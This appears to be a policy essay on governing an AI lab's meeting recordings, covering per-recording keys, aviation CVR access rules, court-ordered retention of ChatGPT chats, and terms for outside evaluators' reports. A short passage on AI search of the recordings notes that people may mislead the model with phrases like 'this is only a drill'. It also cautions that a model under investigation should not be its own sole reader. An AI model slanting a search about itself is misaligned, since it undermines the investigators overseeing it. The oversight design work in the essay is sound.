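Each recording should have its own key. If the whole archive has one key, opening one recording could expose all the others to whoever runs the computer that combines the key shares. Separate keys also make deletion more reliable, because destroying a recording's key makes every encrypted copy of that recording unreadable, including forgotten backups.

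Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues designed *Vanish* to make old emails and other archived data unreadable automatically. The system scattered pieces of each key across a public file-sharing network whose computers soon discarded them. Other researchers then showed that an attacker could cheaply collect the pieces before they disappeared. A lab does better to destroy keys itself on a schedule and log each deletion.

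### How aviation restricts its recordings

Cockpit voice recorders combine automatic recording with strict limits on who can listen. The recorder starts when the aircraft powers up, and the crew doesn't choose what to keep. According to *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the recorder picks up pilots' voices, radio calls, engine noise and the clicks of switches. Investigators use these sounds to work out what caused an accident.

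Early cockpit voice recorders kept only the last 30 minutes of audio and recorded over the rest, which protected the crew's privacy but also destroyed evidence. The NTSB listed 14 cases of overwriting between 2003 and 2018, and in January 2024 it reported at least 14 more. Cookson (2025), in *Some of Our CVR Data Are Missing*, counted 92 airline accidents and incidents from 2014 to 2024 in which investigators couldn't retrieve relevant cockpit recordings, whether because of overwriting or for another reason.

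The United States moved from two-hour to 25-hour cockpit voice recorders later than Europe, which has required the longer ones on larger aircraft built since 2021. According to the FAA, Congress has also told airlines to fit 25-hour recorders to their existing fleets by May 2030. Longer recordings make the limits on their use more important.

Those limits come from Title 49 of the U.S. Code, which forbids the NTSB to release any of the audio to the public. The agency publishes only the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. If a party to a lawsuit asks for the recording, the judge must first review it in private. The judge may then release it to that party only if the party couldn't get a fair trial without it, and only for use in that case.

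The rules inside the NTSB are just as strict. NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019) allows only the recorder specialist, the investigator in charge and two office directors to listen without special approval. A group that usually includes the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union helps write the transcript. Its members sign a nondisclosure agreement and can't take notes out of the room. They write down words and sounds without interpreting them, and the two directors later decide which remarks to remove as irrelevant.

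The accident crew can't join that group, but they may listen to the recording and comment on the transcript. Staff may never play the audio over the telephone or email its contents.

The FAA says nobody has reported it for misusing a recording or giving one to an unauthorised person. That is encouraging, though the agency is describing its own conduct. An AI lab can adopt most of these rules as company policy, but they wouldn't have the law behind them, so a judge wouldn't have to follow them.

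### The order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement because it had trained its models on their articles. They suspected that some ChatGPT conversations would show the models reproducing the text. OpenAI usually deleted unsaved chats after 30 days, but on 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep them (Gülen, 2025, *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*).

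The order covered chats that users had deleted and "temporary" chats they had never expected OpenAI to keep. OpenAI objected that it would have to abandon long-standing privacy norms. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, he suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings.

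The duty to keep newly deleted chats lasted about four and a half months, until 26 September 2025. TechRound reported that Judge Wang formally ended it in an order on 9 October. By then, a separate argument had begun over which chats OpenAI should hand over.

In November, Judge Wang told OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI offered instead to search the sample and hand over only conversations involving the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that she rejected this offer and Judge Stein agreed with her. *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* (Berg, 2026) dates Stein's ruling to 5 January 2026.

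One reason was that chats without any of the publishers' text might still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that satisfied Judge Wang on privacy: she had cut the number of chats from tens of billions to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the publishers could use the chats.

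In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order also covered parts of Greg Brockman's journal, which had already embarrassed him in the Musk case.

These were customers' chats, but a court could treat a lab's meeting recordings the same way. Encryption would help little, because a judge can order the holders of a split key to use it. A legal hold can also suspend deletion, so the lab should tell staff that it will delete recordings on schedule "unless the law requires us to keep them".

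Courts also apply different standards for opening the records in the two examples. A judge can open cockpit audio only after finding that a fair trial depends on it. OpenAI had to hand over millions of chats because they were relevant and the judges thought the safeguards adequate. An AI lab should plan for the standard applied to OpenAI.

### Who inside and outside the lab may open it

People need different parts of the record, so the lab should set a separate limit for each group.

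| Reader | Normal access | To open a content record |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff | Event logs | An approved request about a specific incident |
| Board | A list of every opening and every refusal | A decision by independent directors, without needing the chief executive's consent |
| Regulator | Reports and documents the law requires | A legal demand, or the lab's agreement |
| Outside evaluator | Documents agreed in the contract | An approved request tied to the question under evaluation |

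**Security staff** can do most of their work with event logs. If they can also play any recording, a spy needs to recruit only one of them to get access to every recording. The **board** needs a way to open recordings without going through management, because managers may be under investigation. Any director who attended the recorded meeting should take no part in deciding whether to open the recording.

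A regulator may pass on what it receives, so a lab should ask how the regulator protects trade secrets before volunteering a recording. The law governing the NTSB is a reasonable model. It lets the agency share a trade secret with another federal agency or a congressional committee that asks for it, or with a court that will keep it confidential. The NTSB can also disclose the secret to the public if health and safety require it, normally after giving the company a chance to comment.

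### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators are the hardest case because they must learn a lab's secrets to judge its safety and then tell the public something useful. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter in reply, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, setting conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies.

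The companies were less generous in private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from working inside two labs at once.

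The companies dispute parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). It keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it doesn't want to approve whole reports, that it removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

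Both sides have a point. A training method that makes a model dangerous may also be the lab's most valuable secret, and another person told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments over what to remove. But a right to approve the whole report, even if only new firms have it, lets a lab block a finding because it is embarrassing. A right to remove specific secrets gives the lab much less control, provided readers can tell whether the cuts matter.

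METR has tried that arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gave each company a private report on the risk of AI agents acting against the company's interests. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but METR says they had no editorial control. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. Readers therefore have to rely on METR, rather than the labs, to judge whether the cuts matter.

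The terms under which METR assessed models and controls would also suit an evaluator who reads meeting transcripts. The lab could remove a secret from the published report, and the evaluator could say whether the missing part affected the conclusion.

Having employees watch the evaluators is a worse idea when the evaluators are reading records or interviewing staff. A researcher is unlikely to criticise a manager in front of that manager's colleague, and the observer would learn which meetings had attracted suspicion. Instead, the lab could have evaluators read transcripts on its own computers, which can block copying and log which files the evaluators open.

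All this access is still largely voluntary. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute for testing. A lab that can withdraw access at any time has a lot of influence over an evaluator, even if it has no right to edit the report.

### Can an AI reader reduce exposure?

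An AI model could search the recordings and show the evaluator only what answers their question. Suppose an evaluator asks whether anyone in 200 hours of meetings mentioned a test result that is missing from the release report. If the model returns ten two-minute passages, the evaluator reads 20 minutes of conversation instead of 200 hours. This would address much of the labs' objection, because evaluators can't pass on to a rival what they haven't read.

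It wouldn't protect the recordings from theft. The model needs the decrypted text, so the computer it runs on becomes an attractive target. The lab should keep that computer off the internet and wipe it after each search.

Narrow answers can also reveal a lot when combined. Ten yes-or-no questions can identify one value out of 1,024, such as a secret setting in a training method. The lab should log every question and agree beforehand on how many may be asked.

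A search can miss things too. If there are five relevant passages and the search has an 80% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it will miss at least one about 67% of the time but all five only about 0.03% of the time. So it is much better at finding the right meeting than at collecting all the evidence. The evaluator should be able to ask for the text around each passage, and for a random sample of meetings in which the model found nothing.

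People may also try to fool the model, for example by typing "this is only a drill" before discussing a real problem. If the investigation concerns one of the lab's own models, that model shouldn't be the only reader.

The ChatGPT case suggests that opponents won't accept a search that the lab controls. OpenAI's offer to hand over only matching conversations would have exposed far fewer chats, but it would have left out any evidence the search wasn't designed to find. It would be fairer for the evaluator to choose the model and write the question, while the lab supplies the computer. The evaluator can check the files against the hashes the lab sent outside, to make sure nobody removed a meeting before the search.

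Using an AI reader this way reduces how much people see. It works best as a first step, before a person reads a limited extract.

### An opening procedure

Suppose the Tuesday group decides to release the model, and it causes harm six months later. The board appoints an investigator, who wants to know whether anyone argued for delay. The lab still has the recording, and opening it requires three of the five key holders.

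1. **Request.** The investigator writes down the question, the part of the meeting needed and the reason the minutes aren't enough. NTSB staff do something similar: they have to explain their role, why they need access, and whether they need the recording or only the transcript.

2. **Approval.** Three holders have to agree, and none of them may have attended the meeting. The lab should name deputies in advance in case several holders were there. If the holders refuse, they give a reason in writing, and the investigator can appeal to the independent directors.

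3. **Limited extract.** A records officer with no stake in the case opens the file and checks its hash against the one held outside the lab. The officer copies only the approved part and marks every cut. If the investigator thinks a cut hides something important, a key holder from outside the lab reads the full passage and decides.

4. **Logged access.** The investigator reads the extract on a lab computer that can't copy or send it. The tamper-evident log stores who opened it, when and under which request. Every month an auditor compares each use of a key with the approved requests, and any use without a request counts as a security incident.

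5. **Notice.** The lab tells the five researchers who opened the recording, which part and why. They can listen to that part and add a comment, but they can't change the original. If notice would warn a suspect, the holders can delay it for 30 days at a time.

6. **Deletion.** When the inquiry ends, the officer destroys the working copies and keeps only the passages that the final report relies on. The original goes back to its normal retention period, unless a legal hold applies. The log entry about the opening stays.

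In an emergency, such as an intruder still in the lab's network, the holders can approve a request by telephone. The investigator then has 24 hours to file it in writing.

The lab should rehearse the procedure twice a year, without warning, using a dummy recording. If each holder is available only 70% of the time, not the assumed 90%, the chance that a proper request succeeds falls from 99.1% to about 84%. Adding two more holders, so that any three of seven can open a recording, would raise that chance to 97%, but the chance of improper opening would roughly triple, to about 0.38%.
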